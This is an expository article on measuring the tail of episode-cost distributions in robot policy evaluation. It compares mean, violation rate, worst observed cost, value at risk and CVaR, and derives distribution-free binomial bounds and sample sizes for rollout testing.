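# Measuring the Tail of Episode Cost in Robot Policy Evaluation

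## Episode cost and the statistics that describe its tail

A robot policy is the rule, now usually a trained neural network, that determines a robot's next action from what it senses. Engineers judge a policy by running it many times, mostly in simulation and sometimes on hardware. One complete run, from reset to termination or a time limit, is called a rollout, or episode. The evaluator assigns a penalty to every undesirable event in the episode, such as a collision, a step inside a hazardous area, or a burst of excess speed, and the sum of these penalties is the episode cost. This cost usually varies between episodes of the same policy, so the policy's safety record is a distribution of costs, and any single safety figure is a summary of that distribution.

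Evaluations usually summarize episode cost by its mean. But a robot that brushes against something in most runs and a robot that runs flawlessly for weeks before having a serious accident can both have a low mean. The highest-cost episodes form the tail of the distribution, and a small set of statistics describes it. Several of these come from finance, where banks and insurers faced the same problem with investment losses.

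### Costs, budgets and what varies between episodes

Write c_t for the penalty at step t of a rollout that lasts T steps. The episode cost is

$$C=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t .$$

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) applies this definition to Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated navigation and locomotion tasks. In the paper's locomotion tasks, the penalty is 1 at every step where the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise. In navigation, it is the number of different violations in progress at that step. An episode has at most 1,000 steps, so the cost ceiling in locomotion (the largest possible episode cost) is 1,000. The sum is undiscounted, so a violation at step 900 counts as much as one at step 9, although the training algorithms discount later penalties. The evaluator sets a budget d, the episode cost they are willing to accept. Tetteh and Fleming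 use d = 25.

Costs differ between episodes of the same policy for several reasons. A policy that samples its actions at random can act differently in identical situations. The robot's initial state varies, as do the layout of the scene and the objects in it. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, add randomness in how the physical state evolves and uncertainty about the simulator's parameters, such as the mass and friction of an object in the robot's hand. Changing the training seed, meaning the random seed of one training run, yields a new policy with its own cost distribution, so the training seed is not a source of variation between episodes of one policy.

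An evaluator chooses which of these sources of randomness to include. Tetteh and Fleming give every episode a fresh layout but have the policy take its mean action instead of a random one. Vincent and colleagues vary only the starting state in their tests on simulated walking and swimming robots. A tail statistic therefore describes a policy under a particular protocol, and the tail over layouts may differ greatly from the tail over action noise in a single layout.

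Constrained reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error under a safety limit, mostly takes the mean as its measure of safety. With R for the return (the total reward for doing the task) and π for the policy, the usual problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le d .$$

Many algorithms enforce the limit through a multiplier, a weight on cost that grows while the estimated mean exceeds d. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the update depends only on the gap between the mean and d. Two policies with the same mean therefore receive the same update, even if their costs are distributed differently across episodes.

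Their example, policy A, has a cost of 100 in 10 of 100 episodes and zero in the other 90. For comparison, policy B has a cost of 200 in 5% of episodes and policy C has a cost of 1,000 in 1%, with zero cost in the rest. All three have a mean cost of 10, which is within a budget of 25, and no limit on expected cost can distinguish them. Yet a bad episode under policy C has the highest cost possible for a locomotion episode, with a violation at every one of its 1,000 steps.

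### The tail statistics

The violation rate is the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a stated limit ℓ:

$$v(\ell)=\Pr[C>\ell].$$

With a limit of 25, it is 10% for policy A, 5% for B and 1% for C. By this measure, C is the safest of the three.

The worst observed cost is simply the largest cost in a sample of n rollouts, M_n = max(C_1, …, C_n). If F(x) = Pr[C ≤ x] is the distribution function of the cost and the rollouts are independent, then

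$$\Pr[M_n\le x]=F(x)^n ,$$

which can only shrink as n grows. An evaluator who runs more rollouts should therefore expect a worse worst case from the very same policy. In 100 rollouts of policy C, the worst observed cost is 0 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and 1,000 otherwise.

The tail quantile, which finance calls value at risk or VaR, is the cost at which the worst share α of episodes begins:

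$$q_\alpha=\max\{z:\Pr[C\ge z]\ge\alpha\}.$$

At α = 0.1 it is 100 for policy A, because exactly a tenth of A's episodes reach that cost. It is 0 for B and C, because fewer than a tenth of each policy's episodes are costly.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. Let F⁻¹(u) be the cost at position u when all possible episodes stand in order from the cheapest (u near 0) to the costliest (u near 1). Then

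$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

For policy B at α = 0.1, the integral covers positions 0.9 to 1. Episode cost is 0 over the first half of that range and 200 over the second half, so the CVaR is 100. CVaR is also commonly called expected shortfall, and Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the two coincide. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most the budget d. All three example policies fail that test, each with a CVaR four times the budget.

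| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly episodes | 100 in 10% | 200 in 5% | 1,000 in 1% |
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Violation rate, limit 25 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Tail quantile, α = 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

Papers define the level differently, so anyone who takes such figures from the literature has to check what it means. Tetteh and Fleming write α for the share of episodes in the tail, so the worst tenth is α = 0.1. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, write the level as β and name 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual choices, which are tail shares of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. They use α for the threshold cost. Vincent and colleagues write τ for 1 − α, so their experiments with CVaR at τ = 0.7 concern the worst 30%. Acerbi and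 Tasche also use α for the tail share, but they count profits as positive, so their tail lies at the low end. A reader who took "CVaR at 0.9" to mean the worst 90% of episodes would compute 11.1 for policy C instead of the correct 100.

### Ties, thresholds and samples

A common short definition of CVaR is "the expected cost, given that the cost reaches the tail quantile". Rockafellar and Uryasev start from this definition, but they assume that the distribution has no jumps, so no single value has a positive probability. Episode costs in robotics violate this assumption because they are often whole numbers, and many episodes may have a cost of exactly zero.

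Policy B shows the damage. Its tail quantile at α = 0.1 is 0, every episode costs at least 0, and so the short definition returns the plain mean, 10. If one counts only episodes strictly above the quantile, the answer is 200. Neither is the average of the worst tenth, which is 100. Acerbi and Tasche give a definition that copes with ties. In terms of costs it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C\,\mathbf{1}\{C>q_\alpha\}\big]+q_\alpha\big(\alpha-\Pr[C>q_\alpha]\big)\Big).$$

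The first term collects the episodes beyond the quantile. The second adds enough episodes that cost exactly q_α to bring the tail's share up to α. This is why *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002) describes CVaR, in general, as a weighted average of the quantile and the losses beyond it. For policy B, 0 and 200 each have a weight of one half. Rockafellar and Uryasev treat ties in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, the sequel to their first paper. Tetteh and Fleming credit the first paper, which sets the problem aside.

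What the first paper does supply is a way to compute CVaR without finding the quantile beforehand. With (x)₊ for the positive part of x, so that (x)₊ = max(x, 0),

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{w}\Big\{w+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-w)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here w is a trial threshold. Raising w by one unit increases the first term by one and reduces the second by Pr[C > w]/α. The total falls while more than a share α of episodes have a cost above w, and rises once fewer do. The minimum is therefore at the tail quantile, where the total equals the quantile plus the average overshoot across the tail, which is CVaR.

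For policy B at α = 0.1, the expression in braces equals 100 + w/2 when w is between 0 and 200, so the best threshold is 0 and the CVaR is 100. For policy A, the expression is 100 at every threshold from 0 to 100, because exactly a tenth of A's episodes lie above each of them. Any of these thresholds could therefore serve as the quantile. Vincent and colleagues define the quantile as the smallest candidate, which is 0 for policy A, while the definition used here gives 100. The CVaR is 100 under both definitions.

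Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted the formula for choosing portfolios, since one can minimise over the threshold and the portfolio together. Pariente and Indelman (2024), in *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees*, use it for agents that must plan with an incomplete view of their surroundings, and they estimate CVaR from a sample by putting the sample average in place of the expectation. Sort the n observed costs so that C₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ C₍ₙ₎, and let k be the whole-number part of αn. The minimisation then works out to

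$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\Big[\sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n}C_{(i)}+(\alpha n-k)\,C_{(n-k)}\Big].$$

When αn is a whole number, the last term vanishes and the estimate is the average of the αn largest costs. Tetteh and Fleming run 100 episodes at α = 0.1 and average the ten costliest. With 25 rollouts, αn is 2.5, so the formula uses the two largest costs in full and half of the third. If those costs are 300, 120 and 60, the estimate is (300 + 120 + 30)/2.5 = 180. Rounding αn down to two would give 210, and rounding up to three would give 160. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the rounded-down version converges to the true value as the number of rollouts grows, so the choice hardly matters in a large sample. In this example with 25 rollouts, it changes the estimate by up to 50, which is twice the budget.

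The sample quantile does not converge when more than one threshold qualifies as the quantile, as with policy A at α = 0.1. Acerbi and Tasche note that it keeps returning to both ends of the interval of qualifying thresholds, however many rollouts one adds. In 100 rollouts of policy A, the sample quantile is the tenth-largest cost, which is 100 about 55% of the time and 0 otherwise. An average over the tail does converge, though its error in a finite sample can be large.

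### When CVaR only repeats the mean

The three policies have the same mean and, at α = 0.1, the same CVaR. This is no accident of the numbers. For any cost that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

The left side holds because the average of the costliest episodes cannot be lower than the average of all of them. For the right side, recall that the mean is the integral of F⁻¹ over every position from 0 to 1:

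$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du\;\le\;\int_{0}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du=\mathbb{E}[C].$$

The gap between the two integrals is the total cost of the episodes outside the tail. It is zero exactly when all of those episodes have zero cost, which means that the share of episodes with nonzero cost is at most α. CVaR then equals the mean divided by α, so reporting it alongside the mean adds no information. This is the case for policy C, which has a mean of 10 and a CVaR of 100.

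The inequality also settles some cases of tail safety without any tail statistic. With α = 0.1 and d = 25, a policy whose mean is at most 2.5 is certainly tail-safe, and a policy whose mean exceeds 25 certainly is not. In between, everything depends on how the cost spreads. A policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode has a CVaR of 10 and passes; policy A, with the same mean, has a CVaR of 100 and fails. (These are statements about the true mean, which an evaluator can only estimate.)

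So the choice of α carries a lot of weight. For a policy that costs L in a share p of episodes and nothing otherwise,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=L\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

CVaR equals the severity L only when α is no larger than p. At α = 0.05, CVaR separates policy A from the other two but does not separate B from C. At α = 0.01, the CVaRs of A, B and C are 100, 200 and 1,000. Evaluations do not always use such small values of α. Tetteh and Fleming mention an earlier evaluation on modified Safety-Gymnasium tasks that reported CVaR at 0.5 and 0.25. At α = 0.5, all three example policies have a CVaR of 20.

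A very small α leaves few episodes in the tail. With 100 rollouts and α = 0.01, the tail contains a single episode, so the CVaR estimate is just the worst observed cost. A simpler way to recover what CVaR at 0.1 misses here is to report the share of episodes with any cost alongside the mean. Dividing the mean by this share gives the average cost of a costly episode, which is 10/0.1 = 100 for policy A, 10/0.05 = 200 for B and 10/0.01 = 1,000 for C. If the share is below α, CVaR adds no information to these two numbers.

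The right level depends as much on how many episodes the robot will run as on statistics. A robot that runs policy C for 50 episodes a day will have a disastrous episode every two days on average, so its owner would probably want a separate statistic for the worst 1%.

Some evaluations assign an episode a cost of 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The formula above then reduces to CVaR = min(1, p/α), where p is the failure rate. This is the failure rate rescaled and capped at 1, so an evaluator loses no information by reporting the failure rate alone.

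### What each statistic leaves out

The violation rate does not measure how far a cost exceeds the limit. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider limits on violation probabilities suitable for yes-or-no events, such as collisions, but unsuitable when outcomes vary by degree. The worst observed cost reflects severity but not frequency. If the worst cost in a sample of 100 rollouts is 1,000, a hundred more rollouts at 1,000 would leave it unchanged.

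The mean and standard deviation together do not determine CVaR either, though they would if costs were normally distributed. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 1.75 at α = 0.1. For the example policies, this formula gives roughly 63 for A, 86 for B and 185 for C. The true value is 100 for all three, so the normal approximation is too low for A and B and too high for C.

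A more serious defect of the tail quantile is that it does not depend on how large the costs beyond it are. For policy C at α = 0.1 it is 0, and it would still be 0 if the bad episodes cost a million. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers. One costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The other costs 1, 1.99 or 10¹⁰ with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3 the quantiles are 2 and 1.99, so a robot that minimises the quantile picks the second controller, while one that minimises CVaR picks the first. The quantile's insensitivity to the tail is useful when working from a finite sample. Vincent and colleagues observe that one can then bound a quantile without any prior limit on the tail, whereas a bound on CVaR requires one.

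The quantile also fails subadditivity, which requires that the risk of two costs together never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Acerbi and Tasche give a counterexample with two risky bonds, which can be adapted to robots. Suppose a delivery robot hits a shelf in 6% of episodes and drops its load in another 6%, each at a cost of 100, and the two never happen in the same episode. At α = 0.1, the tail quantile is 0 for each hazard alone but 100 for the total cost, because 12% of episodes now incur a cost of 100. An evaluator who checked each hazard separately would pass the robot on both. CVaR is 60 for each hazard and 100 for the total, which satisfies the condition because 100 is less than 120. The short definition of CVaR that mishandles ties also fails here, since it gives 6 for each hazard and 100 for the total, which exceeds their sum of 12.

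CVaR also omits information. For episodes outside the tail, it uses only the fact that they rank below it. Inside the tail, it averages costs, so it can fail to distinguish a steady cost of 100 from a rare cost of 1,000, as it does for policies A and C at α = 0.1.

### The case for CVaR in robotics, and the objections

Majumdar and Pavone tried to settle the choice of statistic from first principles. They imagine that anyone who wants to deploy a robot must first give a Robot Certification Agency a deposit large enough to cover the costs the robot might cause. The deposit's size is the measured risk, ρ(C), and they ask what rules a sensible agency would follow in setting it.

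A risk measure is coherent if the deposits it sets obey four rules. If one robot costs at most as much as another in every circumstance, its deposit should be no larger (monotonicity). Adding a fixed cost c should raise the deposit by exactly c (translation invariance). Multiplying all costs by a positive constant should multiply the deposit by the same constant (positive homogeneity). Two robots together should need no larger a deposit than the two separately, since one may do well when the other does badly (subadditivity, ρ(C + C′) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(C′)). Majumdar and Pavone add two further rules. When two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for their sum should equal the sum of their deposits, and two robots with the same distribution of costs should get the same deposit.

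CVaR satisfies all six rules, and the tail quantile fails only subadditivity. The mean plus a multiple of the variance, a popular measure in robotics, fails four of the six, including monotonicity. (Majumdar and Pavone say it satisfies only the rule about equal distributions, but it also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.) Suppose four disturbances are equally likely, and one controller costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 under them while another costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is never worse and is better under one disturbance, but its mean plus variance is 3.75 and the second's is 3.4375, so a robot that minimises this sum picks the second. As a precedent for using CVaR, Majumdar and Pavone cite the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks and in 2014 changed its guidelines on market risk from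 the quantile to CVaR.

This is a good argument against the quantile and mean plus variance, but not against the mean or the worst possible cost, which both satisfy all six rules. Majumdar and Pavone reject those two on other grounds. They doubt that a passenger would be content to hear that a car does not crash on average, and they remark that a car designed never to crash would stay in the garage. Any measure that satisfies all six rules is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, ranging from the mean (α = 1) to the worst case (α near 0). The rules therefore don't determine α or the weights, and the three-policy example suggests that much of the difficulty lies in choosing them.

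A second benefit of coherence is that every coherent measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at α = 0.1, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as the evaluator assumed. In the worst case, the 1% chance of disaster under policy C becomes 10%, the 5% under B becomes 50%, and the 10% under A becomes certainty, so the expected cost is 100 for each policy. CVaR can therefore hedge against an evaluation that underestimated the frequency of bad outcomes by up to a factor of ten, but not against a kind of accident to which the evaluation gave no probability.

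Majumdar and Pavone themselves raise some of the objections. They assume that costs are sums of money, but the penalties in robot benchmarks usually are not. If the penalty is the number of steps in violation, one episode with 1,000 such steps counts as much as ten episodes with 100 each. Whether that is right depends on what happened in those episodes. A wheel that rests in a marked zone for the whole run may do less harm than a hard knock that lasts one step. This objection applies equally to the mean. Resolving it requires a better cost function, whichever statistic is used.

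They are also unsure whether subadditivity should hold in low-level control. Their example is a humanoid robot whose cost has one term for leaning away from the vertical and another for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so a separate deposit for each has no clear meaning, and they leave open whether the rules on diversification should apply. This doubt seems less pressing for the safety of whole episodes. Separate hazards do add up there, as they do for the delivery robot, and an evaluator has good reason to want the total risk to be no greater than the sum of the separate risks.

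The most serious objection to CVaR of the total episode cost is that it can be inconsistent over time. A prospect can be unacceptable under CVaR now even if it will be acceptable in every situation that can come next, which a consistent measure should not allow. Suppose that the budget is 25 and that half of a robot's episodes take place in a cluttered corridor, where the cost is always 25, and half in an open hall, where the cost is 250 in 1% of episodes and zero otherwise. In either place the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 25, which meets the budget. Over all episodes together, the worst tenth consists of 0.5% that cost 250 and 9.5% that cost 25, so the CVaR is 36.25. It is higher because most episodes in the hall's own worst tenth had zero cost, and in the combined tail corridor episodes that cost 25 replace them.

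Majumdar and Pavone's remedy is to apply a risk measure one step at a time, with each step including the assessed risk of the next. They concede that the nested result is hard to interpret, whereas "the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes" is easy to understand. The inconsistency is a fault for a robot that must replan as it goes, but an evaluator who scores finished episodes makes no decisions partway through and can reasonably prefer the measure that people understand. The problem with the corridor and the hall still affects evaluators, because a policy can be tail-safe in every scene and still fail the same test, at the same level and budget, over the mixture of scenes.

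## What a set number of rollouts proves about quantiles, worst cases and violation rates

The example specified the cost distributions of policies A, B and C, but the evaluator of a real policy has only the costs of n rollouts. Conclusions drawn from these costs about the tail quantile, the violation rate and the worst observed cost need no assumption about the shape of the distribution, because all three depend only on which side of a threshold each cost falls. Whatever the threshold, each independent rollout has the same probability of exceeding it, so the number of rollouts that do follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. This holds whether the costs are whole numbers, mostly zero or heavily skewed. The mean and CVaR also depend on how far costs fall beyond the threshold, which the count does not measure.

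A distribution-free bound can still be wrong if the sample happens to be a lucky one. The evaluator chooses a tolerable error probability δ, and 1 − δ is the confidence. At δ = 0.05, at least 95% of evaluations carried out in the same way would produce a correct bound. Write

$$B(k;n,p)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

for the probability of at most k crossings in n rollouts when each crosses with probability p. (Figures below that carry no source's name are the author's own arithmetic, mostly from this formula.)

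### Bounding the tail quantile

Suppose the evaluator wants a number that the tail quantile q_α very probably does not exceed. Draw the line at q_α itself, although nobody knows where that is. By definition, a rollout's cost reaches q_α with probability at least α. Now rank the n costs from the largest down. The m-th largest lies below q_α only if fewer than m rollouts reached q_α, so

$$\Pr[\,m\text{-th largest cost}<q_\alpha\,]\;\le\;B(m-1;n,\alpha).$$

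The right-hand side depends only on m, n and α, and the evaluator takes the largest m for which it is at most δ. The m-th largest cost is an upper bound on q_α with confidence 1 − δ. This is Theorem 1 of Vincent and colleagues, who count from the smallest cost, so their k is n − m + 1.

With 100 rollouts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two relevant values are

$$B(4;100,0.1)=0.024,\qquad B(5;100,0.1)=0.058 .$$

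The first is below 0.05 and the second above it, so m − 1 = 4 and the bound is the fifth-largest cost. The sample's own estimate of the quantile is the tenth-largest cost, and the bound is five places higher because it must hold with 95% confidence. This gap shrinks relative to the sample size as the sample grows. With 1,000 rollouts, the estimate is the 100th-largest cost and the bound is the 85th-largest.

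Ties do not invalidate the bound. If several episodes have a cost of exactly q_α, the probability that an episode's cost reaches q_α may be more than α, which makes the bound more likely to hold. A valid bound can still be far too high. For policy B, which has a cost of 200 in 5% of episodes, the quantile at α = 0.1 is 0, but the fifth-largest of 100 costs is 200 in 56% of evaluations.

Vincent and colleagues trace the bound to work in statistics from 1945 and suspect that many practitioners do not know about it. They describe its application to policy performance as new. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had used the same argument in 2022 to bound a robot's regret, but with samples of possible reward functions rather than rollouts. To check the bound, Vincent and colleagues took a simulated running robot, set α = 0.3 and δ =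 0.2, and computed the bound 1,000 times, each time from a fresh batch of 100 rollouts. Some of the bounds fell below the true quantile, but no more than the fifth that δ allows.

### The smallest useful sample

The largest cost, m = 1, requires the fewest rollouts. It misses q_α only when every rollout stays below q_α, which has probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

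$$(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)} .$$

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − α) is negative. At 95% confidence and α = 0.1, the ratio is −2.996/−0.1054 = 28.4, so the evaluator needs 29 rollouts. The same calculation gives 59 for α = 0.05, 299 for α = 0.01 and 2,995 for α = 0.001. For small α, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, so making α ten times smaller requires about ten times as many rollouts. With fewer rollouts than the minimum, no ranked cost is a valid bound at the chosen confidence. For example, the largest of 20 costs bounds the quantile at α = 0.1 with only 88% confidence.

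Other fields have long used this rule. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) credits its use in control theory to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene and, independently, to Khargonekar and Tikku. Nuclear engineers call it Wilks' formula, and *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes its popularity there to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

### Bounding the violation rate

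For a violation rate, the evaluator knows where the line is, since it is the limit ℓ, and the unknown is the probability v of crossing it. After k violations in n rollouts, the upper bound in Theorem 4 of Vincent and colleagues is

$$\bar v=\max\{p:\;B(k;n,p)\ge\delta\}.$$

The procedure rules out a candidate violation rate p if the probability of seeing k or fewer violations at that rate is below δ. The sample would be implausibly good for a policy with that rate. The upper bound is the largest candidate left. The chance of ruling out the true rate is below δ, because this happens only when k is among the lowest counts, which together have a probability below δ. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934.

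Many of the usual intervals for a proportion give no such guarantee. The textbook Wald interval adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate. After zero violations, the rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero, which would mean that violations are impossible. Vincent and colleagues note that no method can improve on Clopper–Pearson without adding randomness.

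With zero violations, B(0; n, p) = (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound has a simple form:

$$\bar v=1-\delta^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}\quad\text{at }\delta=0.05 .$$

The approximation follows from writing δ^(1/n) as e^(−ln(1/δ)/n) and using e^(−x) ≈ 1 − x for small x. When δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so the evaluator can divide three by the number of rollouts. This is the "rule of three". It is slightly conservative, giving 3% after 100 flawless rollouts when the exact bound is 2.95%.

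Hardware trials are usually far fewer, because each one takes time and equipment. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that they often also need human effort for supervision and resets. After twenty trials without a violation, the true violation rate could still be 13.9%, and after fifty it could still be 5.8%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that proving a failure rate of at most one in a billion takes about three billion failure-free runs.

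With 100 rollouts, the bound rises to 4.7% after one violation, 6.2% after two, 8.9% after four and 10.2% after five. An evaluator who wants to show a rate of at most 10% can therefore accept at most four violations. This matches the quantile calculation, where the bound was the fifth-largest cost, because the m-th largest cost is at most ℓ exactly when at most m − 1 rollouts exceed ℓ. Showing that q_α is at most ℓ is thus the same test as showing that the violation rate at limit ℓ is at most α, and one table of sample sizes works for both.

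| Violations seen | Ranked cost that bounds q_α | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | largest | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | second-largest | 46 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | third-largest | 61 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | fourth-largest | 76 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |

(Rollouts needed at 95% confidence; author's own arithmetic.)

Allowing for one violation raises the number of rollouts required by more than half. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) applies the same bound to language models. With 299 trials and no failures, the bound proves a success rate of just over 99%, but a single failure reduces that to 98.4%. A follow-up in the paper used 473 trials so that it could tolerate one failure and still prove 99%.

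The number of episodes needed grows without bound as the observed failure rate approaches the rate to be proved. To show that the failure rate is at most 5% with 90% confidence, an evaluation needs 45 episodes if there are no failures, 306 if there are ten and 2,275 if there are a hundred, according to *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026). The observed rate in the last case is 4.4%.

Sample sizes like 29 are the smallest that allow a policy to pass, and a good policy may well fail at that size. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on classifiers that may decline to answer, shows how to calculate the chance of passing when planning a test. It is the binomial probability, at the policy's true violation rate, of staying within the permitted number of violations. Suppose a policy violates the limit in 5% of episodes and the evaluator must show that the rate is at most 10%. With 29 rollouts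 and no violations allowed, the policy passes with probability 0.95²⁹, or 23%. With 100 rollouts and four violations allowed, the chance is 44%, and with 200 rollouts and twelve allowed, it is 80%. A violation in the minimum number of rollouts is therefore only weak evidence that the policy is bad.

Vincent and colleagues also tested the procedure in simulation, on a four-legged robot whose torso had to stay within a height range in at least 70% of rollouts. They drew 20 random action sequences and tested each 1,000 times. Each test used ten rollouts and δ = 0.2, so a sequence could fail one rollout and still pass. Every sequence that broke the 70% requirement passed fewer than a fifth of its tests, consistent with the theorem's limit of δ.

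### The worst observed cost

The worst observed cost M_n is the ranked cost with m = 1. With 95% confidence, a new rollout has at most a 1 − 0.05^(1/n) chance of costing more than M_n, or about 3/n. This bound comes from ranks, so it holds even though the evaluator sets the threshold M_n after seeing the data, which would invalidate an ordinary violation-rate bound. The bound doesn't limit how far above M_n the new rollout's cost could be.

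The highest observed cost tends to rise as rollouts are added. Among n + 1 independent rollouts of one policy, each is equally likely to have the highest cost, so the last one sets a new record with probability at most 1/(n + 1), and exactly 1/(n + 1) if ties cannot occur. After 100 rollouts this probability is about 1%, and new records continue to occur, less and less often, until the sample reaches the highest cost the policy can produce. For Policy C, which has a 1% chance of a cost of 1,000, the expected highest cost is 96 in ten rollouts, 634 in 100 rollouts and almost exactly 1,000 in 1,000 rollouts.

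Maxima from samples of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. Suppose two laboratories test the same policy, one with 100 rollouts and the other with 1,000. If ties cannot occur, each of the 1,100 rollouts is equally likely to have the highest cost, so the larger sample contains the overall maximum with probability 1,000/1,100, or 91%. Sample size also determines which quantile the maximum bounds. The largest of 29 costs bounds the quantile at α = 0.1, and the largest of 299 bounds it at α = 0.01. A fairer comparison would divide the larger sample into blocks of the smaller size and average the blocks' maxima.

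Equal sample sizes remove this bias but leave a lot of noise. In 100 rollouts, policy C's costly event has a 37% chance of not occurring, while policy B almost always has at least one episode that costs 200. Ranking by worst observed cost would therefore rate C as better than B in about 36% of such comparisons, although C's worst episodes cost five times as much as B's.

Nuclear safety analysts have measured this weakness. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) applied Wilks' formula to a normal distribution whose true 95th percentile is 1.645. The largest of 59 runs gave 2.313, or 41% too high. The second-largest of 93 runs was 29% too high, and the third-largest of 124 gave 2.034, about 24% too high. Lee, of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, found that a limit taken from the largest run fluctuated as much as the uncertainty it was meant to capture, and recommends using the third-largest run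 or one ranked lower. The same advice suits robot evaluation in simulation, where running 124 rollouts instead of 59 rarely adds much time or compute.

### Conditions for the bounds

The binomial formula requires independent rollouts. Resetting a simulator between rollouts usually makes them independent, but jobs in a continuous run depend on the state that earlier jobs left behind. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, therefore recommends counting whole runs or allowing for the dependence. If 100 rollouts come from ten scenes and the scene alone decides the outcome, the evaluator has only ten independent observations. If none has a violation, the evaluator can conclude only that the violation rate is at most 26%, rather than the 3% that 100 independent rollouts would support.

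The policy must also be fixed before the test. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical policies, each with its own rollouts and bound. An evaluator who picks the policy with the lowest bound has only picked the luckiest sample. With 20 candidates and a 95% bound on each, the chance that the selected bound is correct may be as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36%. They correct for this by lowering the error probability for each of the m candidates to 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). For 20 candidates at δ = 0.05 this is 0.0026, which raises the minimum at α = 0.1 from 29 to 57 rollouts per policy. When they tested 20 candidate plans for a simulated hand turning an egg-shaped object, with 30 rollouts of each, only the corrected bound reached its stated confidence. Choosing among training seeds raises the same problem. *SafeRestore* (2026), on image restoration, warns that if users may choose any of five separately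 certified policies, an error probability of 10% can grow to 50%.

The number of rollouts also must not depend on the results. An evaluator might run 29, see a violation, continue to 46 in the hope of seeing no more, and go on in the same way to 61 and 76. Each row of the table is valid by itself, but a policy with a true violation rate of 10% would pass at one of these four stages with probability 10.3%, about twice the intended 5%. GS and colleagues suggest extending a test while success remains feasible, which has this flaw unless the evaluator corrects for the repeated checks, as some sequential tests do.

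The bounds apply only to the distribution that produced the rollouts. Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator matches reality exactly but concede that this is never true in practice, so a bound from simulation may fail on hardware or in unfamiliar scenes.

When every condition holds, 95% confidence means that an unsafe policy passes at most 5% of the time. More than 5% of the policies that pass may still be unsafe. Suppose that 90 of 100 policies are slightly too dangerous and pass 5% of the time, while the other ten are safe and pass half the time. On average, 4.5 unsafe policies and five safe ones pass, so almost half of the approvals are wrong. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) found this pattern in simulated safety tasks with δ = 0.1. False certificates never exceeded 7.8% of all attempts, but they made up between 7% and nearly 100% of the certificates issued. That share was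 highest on tasks where fewer than 5% of attempts earned a certificate. Evaluators who publish only the policies that passed should therefore also publish how many they tested.

### Severity beyond the line

The violation rate and the tail quantile are both insensitive to how severe the bad episodes are, and neither bound corrects this. Policy C's bad episodes have a cost of 1,000, yet the fifth-largest cost is zero in 99.7% of 100-rollout evaluations.

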